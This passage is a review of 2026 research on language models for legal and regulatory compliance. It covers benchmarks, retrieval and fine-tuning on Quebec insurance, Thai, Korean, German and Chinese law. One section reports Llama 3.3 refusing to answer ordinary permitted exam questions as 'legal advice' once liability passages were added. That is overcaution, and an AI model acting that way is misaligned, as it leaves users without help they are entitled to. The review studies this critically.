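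From October 2025 to January 2026, the first institution ran the system alongside its manual process on 9,847 regulatory updates. Analysts confirmed 1,127 of the 1,243 gaps the system flagged. The manual process caught 47 gaps that the system missed, three of them critical, and the system found 24 that the manual process did not. Guo and colleagues report recall of 96% (1,127 out of 1,174), but this leaves out any gap that both the system and the manual process missed. Analysts reviewed every result, so the trial doesn't show that the system is safe to use alone.

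For this trial, Guo and colleagues lowered a threshold from 0.60 to 0.45 to catch more gaps, but their account of the change is hard to follow. The system flags a pair when the obligation and the policy match too poorly, so a lower threshold should flag fewer pairs, yet they report that it flags more. Their benchmark results at the lower threshold also imply about 480 labels for 423 pairs. The counts from the trial are therefore better evidence for that setting than the benchmark results.

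### Finding a problem that nobody mentioned

In a rating task, the model is asked about compliance and given the rule to apply, but an employee who asks a chatbot for help with a project mentions neither. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, tested 24 models on 4,435 requests that contain an unstated legal problem under Chinese or EU law. In one, a user wants to automate a process that lowers candidates' scores based on their previous salary. The models had no legal texts or tools and were told only to answer directly and concisely.

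Each request has a list of points that the answer must include and a list of things it must not recommend. The score is

0.6 × share of required points included + 0.4 × share of prohibited points avoided.

In the salary example, a good answer explains that previous salary may act as a hidden proxy for a protected characteristic. It also calls for criteria that are relevant, explainable and tested for bias, and for human review with a right of appeal. An answer that makes only the first of these three points and recommends nothing prohibited scores 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4, or 60%, while a bare refusal scores 40%.

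Three legal experts, also working without tools, averaged 72.8% on a sample of about 90 requests. On the full set, GPT-5.5 scored 79.3%, GPT-5.4 78.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 72.9%. The other 21 models scored below the experts, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with 49.0%. Gemini made 30% of the required points and avoided 78% of the prohibited ones, so it sometimes helped with what it should have questioned.

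GPT-5.5 scored higher than the experts, but its lead may reflect fuller answers more than better judgment, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 spots more problems than a lawyer. The experts never recommended anything prohibited. They lost marks only for leaving out required points, of which they made 55%, and Zhang and colleagues had asked them for a brief explanation of each risk. On requests that conflict with public morals, the experts scored exactly 60%, which is what someone would get by naming only the central problem. GPT-5.5's published score of 79.3% is also inconsistent with its published shares of required and prohibited points, which would give 90.7%, though either figure is above the experts' score. The same calculation reproduces the published scores of GPT-5.4 and the experts.

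### Why the Swiss scores are so much lower

Part of the difference from the Swiss 6.4% comes from how the results were scored. Where kappa was 0.86, exact agreement was 60% of the excerpts, and a system that never reported a gap could score about 50 on Guo and colleagues' measure. The Swiss items required an open-ended list of gaps, so a model with no information about a circular's requirements will score close to zero.

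Supplying the text is the only possible cause of the contrast that any of these studies isolates. It raised GPT-4o's kappa on the AI Act by about 0.12, which is much too little to explain the whole contrast. The effect could be larger for a FINMA circular, because a model that has barely seen the circular in training can recall less of it. Guo and colleagues' comparison with and without retrieval doesn't settle this, since each pair already includes the obligation and retrieval only adds related provisions.

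How well known the law is may also affect the results, as it did in Alrajeh's test of article numbers, but nobody has made the same comparison for gap analysis. A model should depend less on memory when the rule is in its prompt, so how well known the law is probably matters most when the prompt leaves the rule out.

The evidence can't isolate the effect of asking for a rating or label instead of an open answer. GPT-oss 120B classified all 15 Quebec statements correctly but got only 2.2% of the FINMA items right, and it didn't have the specific applicable provisions in either test. But besides asking for a single score, the Quebec task involved blatant violations and familiar principles. EADC shows that newer models can give good open answers without any legal text, at least when the required points are general principles such as fairness and transparency. The FINMA items instead required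 the specific contents of circulars.

Researchers could reuse the 59 Swiss gap analyses to separate the effect of supplying the circular from the effect of the question format. They would run each analysis with and without the circular in the prompt, and ask either for an open list of gaps or for a yes-or-no answer on each requirement. The yes-or-no format would reveal part of the answer, because asking about outside providers would lead the model to look for them. A bank that wants to use this easier format therefore needs a complete list of requirements first.

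## The same models with and without retrieval

One way to measure what legal texts add is to ask a model the same questions from memory and with retrieved passages in the prompt. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Quebec Insurance* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2026) did this with 51 models and 807 insurance questions. The best model from memory, OpenAI's o3, rose from 76.1% to 78.7% with retrieval. The second best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 74.7% to 14.1%, though most of that fall probably had little to do with insurance law.

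### Fifty-one models on Quebec insurance questions

Quebec lets insurers sell policies entirely online, so customers may have no human agent to explain the contract. To test whether a model could explain it instead, Beauchemin and Khoury took questions from 25 handbooks that prepare insurance representatives for certification. The handbooks exist only on paper, so the models had probably never seen the questions. In one question, a golfer hit on the head by a ball sues the club, and the model must pick the irrelevant defence. Each question has four options, and the models were told to answer with a single letter.

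For the second run, a search by meaning picked the five closest passages from a collection of legislation, standard contracts and regulatory guidance. Another component shortened them before they went into the prompt.

| Model | From memory | With retrieval | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.1% | 78.7% | +3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.9% | 73.2% | +6 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 36.3% | 71.8% | +35 |
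| GPT-4.1 mini | 59.2% | 65.8% | +7 |
| Mistral Medium | 62.8% | 47.6% | −15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 38.4% | −27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 14.1% | −61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.5% | 1.0% | −60 |

(The paper's text credits GPT-4o mini with the 65.8%, but its results table gives that model 56.3%.)

With retrieval, 26 of the 51 models scored higher and 25 scored lower, though many of these changes could be due to chance. Beauchemin and Khoury use a strict significance threshold of 0.001, so on 807 questions, a model that scores around 60% has to change by about eight percentage points to pass. Applying a standard version of their test to the published averages leaves eight clear gains and 21 clear falls. o3's gain is too small to pass the test.

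Beauchemin and Khoury call retrieval a "knowledge equalizer", mainly because of DeepSeek-reasoner's results. They infer from its score of 36.3% without retrieval that it had memorised little Quebec law. But DeepSeek-chat, from the same company, scored 58.2% without retrieval, so DeepSeek-reasoner's low score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. DeepSeek-chat's gain of about ten points with retrieval may be a better estimate of what the retrieved passages contributed.

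The passages were also a poor match for the exam, because they cover automobile insurance and the exam covers damage insurance in general. Rules about cars do not help with the golfer's case, for example. A collection that covered the whole syllabus might have helped more models. Even the best result left about one answer in five wrong, and Beauchemin and Khoury conclude that a human should still check the advice.

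### Why some scores collapsed

Guessing a letter every time would score about 25%, so ignorance can't explain scores of 14% and 1%. Beauchemin and Khoury found two causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro often located the relevant information but wrote a long explanation, which the scoring program marked as zero because it expected one letter. Llama 3.3 often treated the question as sensitive because of the passages about legal liability, and refused to give legal advice.

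The paper doesn't report how many of these failures each model had, but a rough estimate is possible for Gemini, which scored 14.1%. If the answers that the program could read were as accurate as Gemini's answers from memory, the program could read only about 19% of Gemini's answers in this test.

When a firm deploys such a system, an answer written as a paragraph will break software that needs a letter, a date, or a yes or no, and a refusal leaves the customer without help. Both problems became severe only when the researchers added the passages and the longer prompt. A firm therefore has to test the complete system with its own documents and instructions, because a model's score from memory doesn't predict how it will behave with them.

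The collapses are much weaker evidence about legal ability, because an unreadable answer may be legally correct and a refusal gives no legal answer to judge. They do not establish Beauchemin and Khoury's claim that retrieval can "actively lobotomize highly capable models". Finding out whether the passages made the models worse at insurance law would require rerunning the test and extracting the chosen option from longer answers. Some of the smaller falls may reflect real errors. Mistral Medium still got nearly half the questions right, so it was evidently answering many of them in the required form, and irrelevant passages about cars may have misled it on others.

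The study also reports a "specialization paradox", in which large general models beat smaller specialised ones. The main example is French-Alpaca, which scored 31.9% from memory and 0.1% with retrieval. It has only eight billion weights, and its developer tuned it for French, not for law. It is also the only model the paper lists as specialised in French. Beauchemin and Khoury deliberately left out models tuned on law, because most of those were trained on English-language common law and Quebec has a civil code. These results therefore don't show whether fine-tuning on the relevant law would help.

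### What newer models gain

The Quebec models date from 2025 or earlier. *NitiBench+* is the best comparison of current models. By 13 November 2026, it had tested 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court decisions. Each model answered from memory, then with a tool that searched the law in force on the date of the decision, and finally with the sections the court had relied on. Three LLM judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's scheme.

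| Model | From memory | With search | With the court's sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.64 | 7.68 | 7.62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

With a search tool available, 27 models scored higher, by up to 2.6 points, and six scored lower, by at most 0.31, far less than in the Quebec collapses. All six were small models, and four of them never used the tool. One of the other two, Pathumma, searched almost three times per question.

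The strongest models gained least because they could already recall a good deal of Thai law. Fable 5.1 scored higher from memory than any open-weight model did with search. It also cited 6,157 sections from memory without inventing any, whereas the older models in Alrajeh's test usually named the wrong article of the Saudi law. But a section that exists may still be the wrong one, and no model's citations from memory matched the court's with an F1 above 0.60. The decisions are public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

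Models given the right sections still did not answer perfectly. Even Fable 5.1 lost almost two points out of ten, which *NitiBench+* attributes to errors in applying the law to the facts. Zubaer and colleagues found the same limit in their German exam opinions. They gave seven models statutes from eight search set-ups, and the largest gain was 4.1 points out of 100. Three of the seven did not improve significantly with any set-up. Supplying nearly all the provisions cited in the sample solution raised scores by only 2 to 6 points. The instructions differed slightly between the runs with and without statutes, so the gains may not be due to the statutes alone.

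Retrieval makes more difference when an answer depends on exact wording. *Legal-R1* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model that scored higher with retrieval on 364 of 500 requests for the text of a provision. In two examples, the model gave the right text only with retrieval. Without it, the model gave an old version of Article 14 of the consumer protection law that lacked a clause on personal information, and recited Article 32 of a law when asked for Article 36.

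German exam opinions earn marks for argument about well-known statutes, so giving the model the text of those statutes adds little. A question about a reporting deadline in a FINMA circular is closer to the Chinese task, so retrieval should help more there if the search finds the circular.

### Why the search misses the rule

Regulations are hard to search because one answer often depends on several documents that use different words. Chae, Yeom and colleagues studied this problem in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), using South Korean fire-safety law, which runs from an act through a decree and a rule to technical standards. They collected 876 questions that people had sent to the National Fire Agency, along with the agency's answers.

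One person asked whether an open-air corridor counts towards a storey's floor area. This matters because a storey whose openings make up no more than one thirtieth of its floor area is legally "windowless" and needs extra equipment, such as sprinklers. The fire-safety decree contains the one-thirtieth rule but refers to a decree under the Building Act for the method of measuring floor area, which is to measure from the centre lines of the walls. The question's wording leads a search to the fire-safety decree instead of the Building Act decree that contains the answer.

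Exceptions can be just as hard to find. Another person asked whether the corridors, toilets and stairs of a sports facility count toward the number of people it may hold. They can be left out if walls of a certain fire resistance enclose them, but this exception is in a note to a table in an annex. Some of the Korean tables and formulas exist only as images, so Chae and colleagues had to transcribe them before any search could find them.

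Keyword search found 23% of the necessary passages in its first ten results, and search by meaning found 54% with the better of two general models. Combining the two methods, as many systems do, reduced this to 50%. Chae and colleagues then used the citations between provisions, raising a passage in the ranking if the top results cite it, but by less if many other passages cite it too. This brought the share found to 55%, and training the search model on fire-safety questions brought it to 58%.

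These misses made the answers much worse. GPT-4o answered 24.5% of the agency's questions correctly from memory, 44.0% with five retrieved passages, and 59.0% when the researchers supplied the right provisions. Retrieval therefore added 19.5 points, and better search could have added another 15. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved only from 11% to 12% with retrieval, and reached 18% with the right provisions. GPT-4o graded all these answers, including its own. Human graders agreed with it on 88% of a sample and were more generous overall.

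*Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better search results for Chinese market regulation. Four retrieval systems found the right passage for 61% to 78% of its 2,475 questions, which cover 480 documents. The task was easier because a language model had written most of the questions, each from a single document. On a score they call precision, Qwen3-max rose from 45% without retrieval to 60% with their own system, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 40% to 58%.

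How a system splits the documents also matters. With Qwen3-max, Li and colleagues report recall of 78% when they split texts by paragraph, 82% by article, and 85% when they used both. This result is plausible because an article usually keeps a duty together with its conditions. The exact figures are less certain, because the same numbers appear under different models in two of the paper's tables.

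Some of the reported failures began with the search. When asked whether someone who buys a drone must register it, the system returned passages about purchases. The duty to register falls on owners, and the search did not connect buying with owning. In other cases it favoured passages that repeated a word from the question or met only some of its conditions. When the search found nothing relevant, the model often wrote a fluent answer anyway.

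Establishing that no rule applies is harder still. A search returns the closest passages whether or not any of them answers the question. If a system has indexed the Saudi data protection law but not its implementing regulations, a question about the 72-hour deadline will probably bring up the law's article on breach notification, which gives the model something plausible to cite. A firm can safely conclude that a provision does not exist only if its collection includes every layer of the rules. Zubaer and colleagues calculated that a perfect search of federal law alone could find only 54% of what their cases require, because almost 39% of the provisions in their model solutions are state law.

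### When only part of the rule arrives

Searches often find one provision and miss another, so a model has to detect when something is missing. Chae and colleagues tested this with 3,395 multiple-choice questions, each of which requires two linked provisions. One option is to abstain because the question can't be answered from the information given. They gave each model the questions with no text, with both provisions, and with only the first provision. Abstaining was the only right answer when the model had just the first provision.

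| Model | No text: correct / wrong / abstained | Both provisions: correct / wrong / abstained | First provision only: abstained / answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6 / 18.5 / 14.9% | 85.2 / 1.3 / 13.4% | 72.1 / 27.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5 / 26.5 / 13.0% | 86.1 / 9.5 / 4.5% | 54.4 / 45.6% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4 / 25.6 / 16.0% | 81.7 / 10.2 / 8.1% | 52.3 / 47.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 / 36.9 / 6.8% | 79.5 / 14.9 / 5.7% | 51.3 / 48.7% |
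| HyperClova X 14B | 65.1 / 30.5 / 4.4% | 84.5 / 10.2 / 5.3% | 43.0 / 57.0% |

Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o seem about equally good when given both provisions, but they differ when the search is incomplete. Suppose a system finds both provisions for 60 questions out of 100 and only the first for the other 40. At these rates, GPT-4o would give about 12 wrong or unsupported answers and Qwen3-32B about 24. GPT-4o would also abstain on eight questions that it had enough text to answer, which would take a reviewer some time but add nothing false to the file.

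Some of the answers GPT-4o gave without the second provision were probably correct, since it picked the right option two times in three with no text at all. The last column is therefore not the share of false answers. Even the correct answers are a problem for compliance work, because the only passage a reviewer can check does not contain the answer.

All five models abstained far more often when given one provision than when given none. But only the prompts with text told them to abstain if the passages did not contain the answer, so the table does not show whether partial text itself makes models more or less cautious. Even when told to abstain, the models answered between 28% and 57% of the questions they should have declined. All five are older than the models on sale in December 2026. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which may have helped it.

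Further training on legal text made the two Qwen models more accurate when given either no text or both provisions, but worse at abstaining when one provision was missing. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the second effect.

### Amended law and the open web

Rules that changed after a model's training are a good test of retrieval, because the model can't have learned the new version. Prior and colleagues tested two models on 115 questions about such rules in German statutes, from memory, with open web search, and with a collection of dated statutes. Their retrieval system takes the date of the events from the question and removes every version not in force on that day. The model names the applicable statute, and then either the system finds the closest paragraphs within it or the model chooses from the table of contents. These two ways of selecting paragraphs did about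 equally well.

The table shows the share of answers with full marks for the outcome and for applying the right version. The last row shows results using the closest paragraphs.

| Source of the law | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | ChatGPT-5.1: version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 40.0% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 5.2% |
| Open web search | 47.0% | 16.5% | 63.5% | 55.7% |
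| Dated statutes | 83.5% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 70.4% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so 40% for the outcome is poor. None of the answers that either model gave from memory earned full marks for reasoning, compared with about half of those given with the dated statutes.

Web search improved Sonnet 3.7's results a great deal and ChatGPT-5.1's hardly at all. Both models could choose whether to search, and ChatGPT-5.1 may often not have done so. A model may not look up a law if nothing in its training data indicates that the law has changed.

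Web search does worse still when an old version of the law applies. In one question, an auditor's negligent report of March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. German law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but the cap has since risen to €1.5 million, so a model that applies today's text wrongly awards the full €1.2 million. On questions like this one, which combine several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 26% of the time from memory, 64% with web search and 74% or 79% with the dated statutes, depending on the search method. ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with web search (39%) than from memory (43%). With web search, the models scored 20 to 24 points out of 100 higher on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones. They showed no significant gap of this kind from memory or with the dated statutes.

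Web search can also return an outdated rule. South Korea replaced its fire-safety code in 2022, but Chae and colleagues report that commercial search engines often rank pages with the old code first, because people have clicked on them for years. *CLaw* describes a similar problem in China, where several versions of a statute circulate online and search results mix them up.

The German experiment somewhat favours the dated statutes. Prior and colleagues wrote the questions from dated versions of six statutes, so the dated statutes always contained the answer. Every question also included a date that a simple program could find, whereas employees often leave the date out. When testing answers from memory, Prior and colleagues told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, although there were none, and to decline if the information was insufficient. Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25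 of 113 questions about a single amended provision. But ChatGPT-5.1 never declined on the questions about recent amendments, and its score still doubled with the dated statutes.

Prior and colleagues chose questions whose answers depend on the version of the law, so using the right version matters more there than in ordinary cases. In *NitiBench+*, 13 open-weight models scored an average of 0.25 points out of ten lower when given the current text of an amended section instead of the old one. Scores fell by 0.45 points when the amendment had changed the rule at issue, and did not fall when it had changed only the wording. When a law had been repealed and the models had no text for it, scores fell by 0.79 points. A search limited to the law in force at the time recovered some of the loss, but it found the sections the court used only 48% of the time.

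*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes an Icelandic service that answers questions about the EU from 742 expert-written articles. Nobody has updated the articles since 2013, so they often lack the information needed to answer questions about recent events, and evaluators flagged them as stale. A bank that builds its own index of FINMA's rules will likewise need someone to keep the index up to date.

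## Experiments that fine-tune on the law

Some researchers fine-tune a model so that it knows the law well enough to answer without looking it up. Others want it to handle retrieved passages better, by choosing the right one or declining to answer if none fits. Still others leave the answering model unchanged and train the small network that runs the search. The aim affects how long the training stays useful. A memorised deadline goes out of date when the rule changes, but a model that has learned to choose between passages can still do so with new ones.

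### Training and retrieval on one statute

Tenants and landlords without lawyers often need little more than to know which provision to read. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) tested how well Qwen2.5-7B could cite Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act and its main regulation when answering questions such as "How much notice must a landlord give to enter my unit?" It compared the original model with versions that added fine-tuning, retrieval, or both.

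The researchers used a language model to turn each section and subsection into questions, with the provision's number as the answer, and trained a LoRA adapter on 1,473 of these question-answer pairs. For retrieval, they combined keyword search with search by meaning to pick five or ten of the 358 sections. In the combined version, they trained the model to pick the right citation from the retrieved candidates. They tested on 27 questions from tenant-law websites.

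| Version | Passages (k) | recall@k | Score | Score ÷ recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | none | – | 0.00 | – |
| Fine-tuned | none | – | 0.148 | – |
| Retrieval only | 5 | 0.815 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Retrieval only | 10 | 0.889 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Both | 5 | 0.815 | 0.333 | 0.41 |
| Both | 10 | 0.889 | 0.481 | 0.54 |

Before fine-tuning, 81% of the model's citations named provisions that do not exist. Fine-tuning cut this to 14.8%, but the score rose only to 0.148 (the two figures match by coincidence). The model had therefore learned what a citation to this Act looks like much better than which one to give, and most of its remaining errors must have been real provisions that don't govern the question. These are harder to catch than invented ones.

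With retrieval, the versions in the table invented no provisions, largely because the prompt told the model to cite only the retrieved passages, all of which are real. This design does not fully prevent invention, since a version that Asaria and colleagues trained on a larger set of examples still had a hallucination rate of 3.7%. That version also scored no better.

To separate searching from choosing, the paper gives a bound:

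score ≤ recall@k × chance of choosing the right passage once the search has found it.

Dividing the score by recall therefore gives a rough idea of how well the model chose. The result is about 0.54 for both the best combined version (0.481/0.889) and the best retrieval-only version (0.44/0.815), so the combined version's lead of about one question is no more than its higher recall would give.

With ten passages, the fine-tuned model chose better than the version without fine-tuning (0.54 against 0.42). Asaria and colleagues suggest that training helps a model ignore the extra irrelevant passages. But with five passages, the fine-tuned model chose worse (0.41 against 0.54). Each gap amounts to about three questions, and the two versions have about the same average score across the two settings.

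The scoring makes the comparison even harder to interpret. The paper calls its score "exact match", but an answer with the right section and the wrong subsection earns half a point. A ratio of 0.54 could therefore mean that the model chose the right section about half the time and usually got the subsection right too, or that it chose the right section nearly every time but rarely the right subsection.

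There are other reasons for caution, most of which the paper states. The researchers ran each version once, and nobody had yet checked the 27 questions by hand. They also chose ten passages as the final setting because it scored best on these same questions, so the score of 0.481 is probably too high. On 150 generated questions, which cover rarely used provisions more evenly, the final model scored 0.327. The result that holds despite these problems is the gap between the versions without retrieval, which scored at most 0.148, and those with it, which scored at least 0.333. The best version still fell well short of the 0.70 target.

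Training on a particular section seems to have mattered little once the search could supply its text. A variant of the combined model scored 0.31 on 330 questions about sections left out of its training, close to the final model's 0.327 on the other generated questions. The comparison is loose because the two models differ slightly.

### What a model retains from training

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tested what a model retains from fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on questions and answers about a software library that was probably too new for the model to know. The model correctly answered about 80% of the test questions that closely resembled the training questions.

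The paper then tested 39 function names that the training had introduced. The purpose of 23 is easy to guess from the name, as with "cancel_job", while the other 16 have less obvious names, such as "test_cache". The model first had to describe each function. If it did so correctly, it then had to supply the name from a description. It described 20 of the 23 functions with obvious names correctly and supplied nine of those names. When it had to pick those nine from lists of similar names, it got only one right. Of the 16 functions with less obvious names, it described three correctly and supplied none of their names. The paper's 0% for uncommon names is therefore based on three cases, although none of the 16 passed both tests.

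An article number resembles the uncommon names, since nothing about "Article 33" suggests data breaches. In other respects the experiment is far from legal work, because it used an old, small model and a small set of software documentation. It does show how a compliance department could overestimate its fine-tuned model. If the department tested the model only on questions like those in the training set, it would see the 80% and miss the failures.

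The theory of rare facts predicts this kind of result, because specialised documents seldom repeat a fact. Developers can add repetition by having a strong model write paraphrases, but this is expensive. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces random words in the training text while keeping the words the model must predict unchanged, which cheaply turns one document into many variants.

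A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model has learned new facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that training on question-and-answer pairs also teaches the expected format and possible shortcuts, and that gains from these are hard to distinguish from gains from new knowledge.

In 2024, Ovadia and co-authors compared fine-tuning with retrieval as ways to add knowledge, and Gekhman and co-authors asked whether fine-tuning on new knowledge encourages hallucination. SaulLM, an early English-language model trained on legal text, dates from the same year. Developers have since replaced the general models of that period, so SaulLM's scores are weak evidence of what fine-tuning can do now.

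In one experiment on technical rules, training appears to have worked better than retrieval. For *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs*, Yasuno (2026) trained a Japanese model with eight billion weights on 715 generated question-and-answer pairs about Japan's standards for rivers and dams. The training took 28.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card. On 100 questions, the model averaged 2.92 points out of 3. A model with 20 billion weights averaged 2.29 alone and 2.62 with retrieval.

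The comparison has three weaknesses. The retrieval system searched a hand-built map of 200 items and 268 links, which left out much of what the standards contain. Yasuno did not test the smaller model without training, so the effect of the training is unknown. The judge was another language model, and Yasuno defines its score as depending only on the question and the answer, so it apparently had no reference answer and may have rewarded answers that merely sounded right.

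Yasuno also discusses three questions on which the larger model, without fine-tuning or retrieval, beat the fine-tuned one. Like a reporting deadline, each answer is a short fact with one correct value, such as a rainfall coefficient or a landslide threshold.

### Tasks on which law-trained models do better

The strongest evidence for fine-tuning comes from German and Chinese law. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models on questions that GPT-4 had written from four major bodies of German law, including the Civil Code. The Quebec study's "specialization paradox" did not involve models trained on law.

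The experiment compared two ways of writing questions and answers about the law. The simpler way was to request them for each section in a single step. The other was to write questions of graded difficulty. Section 857 of the Civil Code, for example, provides that possession passes to the heir. An easy question asks what happens to a dead person's possession. A harder one, which does not mention the section, comes from a client who wants to know whether he must wait for a court before he can get his late brother's belongings. Other questions describe a dispute or require several sections to answer. A reviewing model then discarded about a quarter of the question-and-answer pairs in the graded set as unsupported, vague or repetitive.

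The table shows the share of correct answers for Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5 with reasoning set to minimum. GPT-4.1 graded the open questions. The questions about web documents came with a passage that contained the answer among irrelevant text.

| Model | Civil Code, open | Civil Code, multiple choice | Web documents, open | Web documents, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, untouched | 36.8% | 67.0% | 38.7% | 66.8% |
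| Gemma 3, simple questions | 46.6% | 67.1% | 41.8% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3, graded questions | 76.4% | 75.1% | 54.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.7% | 78.8% | 77.2% | 72.0% |

With the graded questions, Gemma slightly outscored GPT-5 on open questions about the Civil Code. The lead is small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-5 would probably do better with normal reasoning. GPT-5 stayed far ahead on open questions about web documents. Still, Gemma, which has 12 billion weights and can run on a firm's own machines, came close to the much larger GPT-5 on three of the four tests. Gemma's scores on general tests hardly changed, so it had not lost its other abilities.

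The test sections did not appear in the training data, so Gemma can't have learned their contents from it. The gain of almost 40 points on open questions must come from something else, such as better use of what the model already knew or answers in the form the judge expected. Multiple-choice scores, which depend less on the form of the answer, rose by only eight points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model how to answer questions about a well-known code, but much weaker evidence that it can teach a model the contents of a little-known circular.

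The quality of the training questions strongly affected the results. On open questions about web documents, training on the simple questions lowered the score of the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 43.0% to 35.4%, while training on the graded questions raised it to 55.4%.

Chinese courts publish enough judgments to allow training on a much larger scale. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B on 2.73 million examples, each with a query, a chain of reasoning and an answer. The reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so ordinary training pays little attention to the answer. Hu and colleagues therefore average the two parts separately:

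loss = λ × average error on the reasoning + (1 − λ) × average error on the answer.

If the reasoning has 900 words and the answer 100, ordinary training gives the answer a tenth of the weight, while setting λ to 0.5 gives it half. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct results. It also rewarded details such as citing statutes that exist, but each of these extra rewards was dropped once it stopped helping.

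On a benchmark of 3,462 real cases, the model's average score rose from 0.641 to 0.767 after the first stage of training and to 0.779 after the second. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.747, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.729 and GPT-5.1 0.680. The trained model was also better than Gemini at naming the applicable statutes, scoring 0.689 against 0.644, but Gemini predicted fines better.

An eight-billion-parameter model can thus be trained to cite statutes well. But judgments cite the common provisions often, which gives the model the repetition that the theory requires. A circular that few people write about will not yield millions of worked cases. Older law-trained models also did badly on this benchmark, with LuWen scoring 0.373 and DISC-LawLLM 0.448, both well below Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning. A firm using an old specialised model may therefore do better with a newer general one.

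Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, give a clearer picture of which tasks benefit. Among many other models, they tested the law-trained LegalDelta and the general DeepSeek-V3.2 on Chinese law, both without sources and with 128 questions per task:

| Task | LegalDelta | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting criminal charges | 60.9 | 43.8 |
| Predicting prison terms | 20.3 | 13.3 |
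| Analysing cases | 53.9 | 50.0 |
| Naming the applicable article | 81.3 | 78.1 |
| Reciting an article | 52.3 | 63.3 |
| Legal knowledge, multiple choice | 47.7 | 62.5 |
| Advising on real questions | 24.6 | 43.0 |

LegalDelta leads most clearly in predicting charges, where past judgments show directly what courts tend to decide. DeepSeek was much better at recitation, general knowledge and advice, which are closer to regulatory work. Guo and colleagues' bank-compliance system fits this pattern, since further training on regulatory text made the large Llama model worse at finding gaps.

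### Training a model to choose, search and abstain

Training for behaviour needs far fewer examples. Deußer and colleagues used only 150 to 200 to train compact models to answer from a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages. They scored the answers as follows:

score = (support − contradiction + obligations covered + 1) / 3.

Each part runs from 0 to 1 and compares the answer with the retrieved passages. On questions about the Abu Dhabi rulebooks, training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 0.668 to 0.725, Teuken-7B from 0.673 to 0.713, and Gemma 2 2B from 0.594 to 0.666. Two other models could not be trained reliably. Putting three worked examples in the prompt instead of training also raised Qwen to 0.725, but it lowered the scores of Teuken and Gemma.

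A control test makes these gains hard to interpret. Without any passages, Qwen scored 0.657, only 0.011 less than with them, although its answers cited nothing and misstated obligations. The score barely fell because vague answers contradict very little. Removing the passages cut the contradiction part from 0.189 to 0.081, which offset most of the drop in obligations covered, from 0.301 to 0.169. Deußer and colleagues therefore claim only that training improved how the models answer, not that it tied the answers more closely to the sources. Qwen's rise in obligations covered, from 0.301 to 0.409 after training, is better evidence than the total, because this part falls clearly when the passages are missing.

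The improvement mostly did not carry over to other legal material. On questions about Australian case law, the same training lowered Qwen's score from 0.642 to 0.581 and Gemma's from 0.477 to 0.453, but raised Teuken's from 0.559 to 0.586. Deußer and colleagues conclude that a firm with several regulators should expect to prepare training data for each.

Developers can also train a model to abstain from answering. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (Maniyar, Singh and Reddy, 2026) used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model. When the prompt told the model to refuse if the text was insufficient, it refused far too often. Without that instruction, it answered when it had the right text but no longer refused reliably when it had the wrong text.

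They addressed this with preference training, which shows the model two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They preferred the correct answer to a refusal when the prompt contained the right text, and the refusal to the correct answer when it contained the wrong text. They trained the model on 1,918 Australian legal questions, each paired once with the right text and once with the wrong text, and tested it on 150 others.

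| Text in the prompt | Refusals before training | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right text | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| Wrong text | 87.3% | 99.3% |

These are large improvements, but the test was easy. The wrong text came from an unrelated document picked at random, whereas a real search that fails usually returns a passage on the right subject that lacks the answer. A model that has learned to abstain when the text is unrelated may still answer from such a passage. The Korean fire-safety questions with one provision missing would be a much better test. Further training on legal text made two Qwen models worse at abstaining on those questions.

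Maniyar and colleagues could build their pairs automatically because they knew which text was right. For open-ended legal advice, a person or a model has to judge which of two answers is better. Developers often train a separate model, called a reward model, to do this. But *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which covers mainly Chinese law, found that strong general models judged legal answers more reliably than existing reward models.

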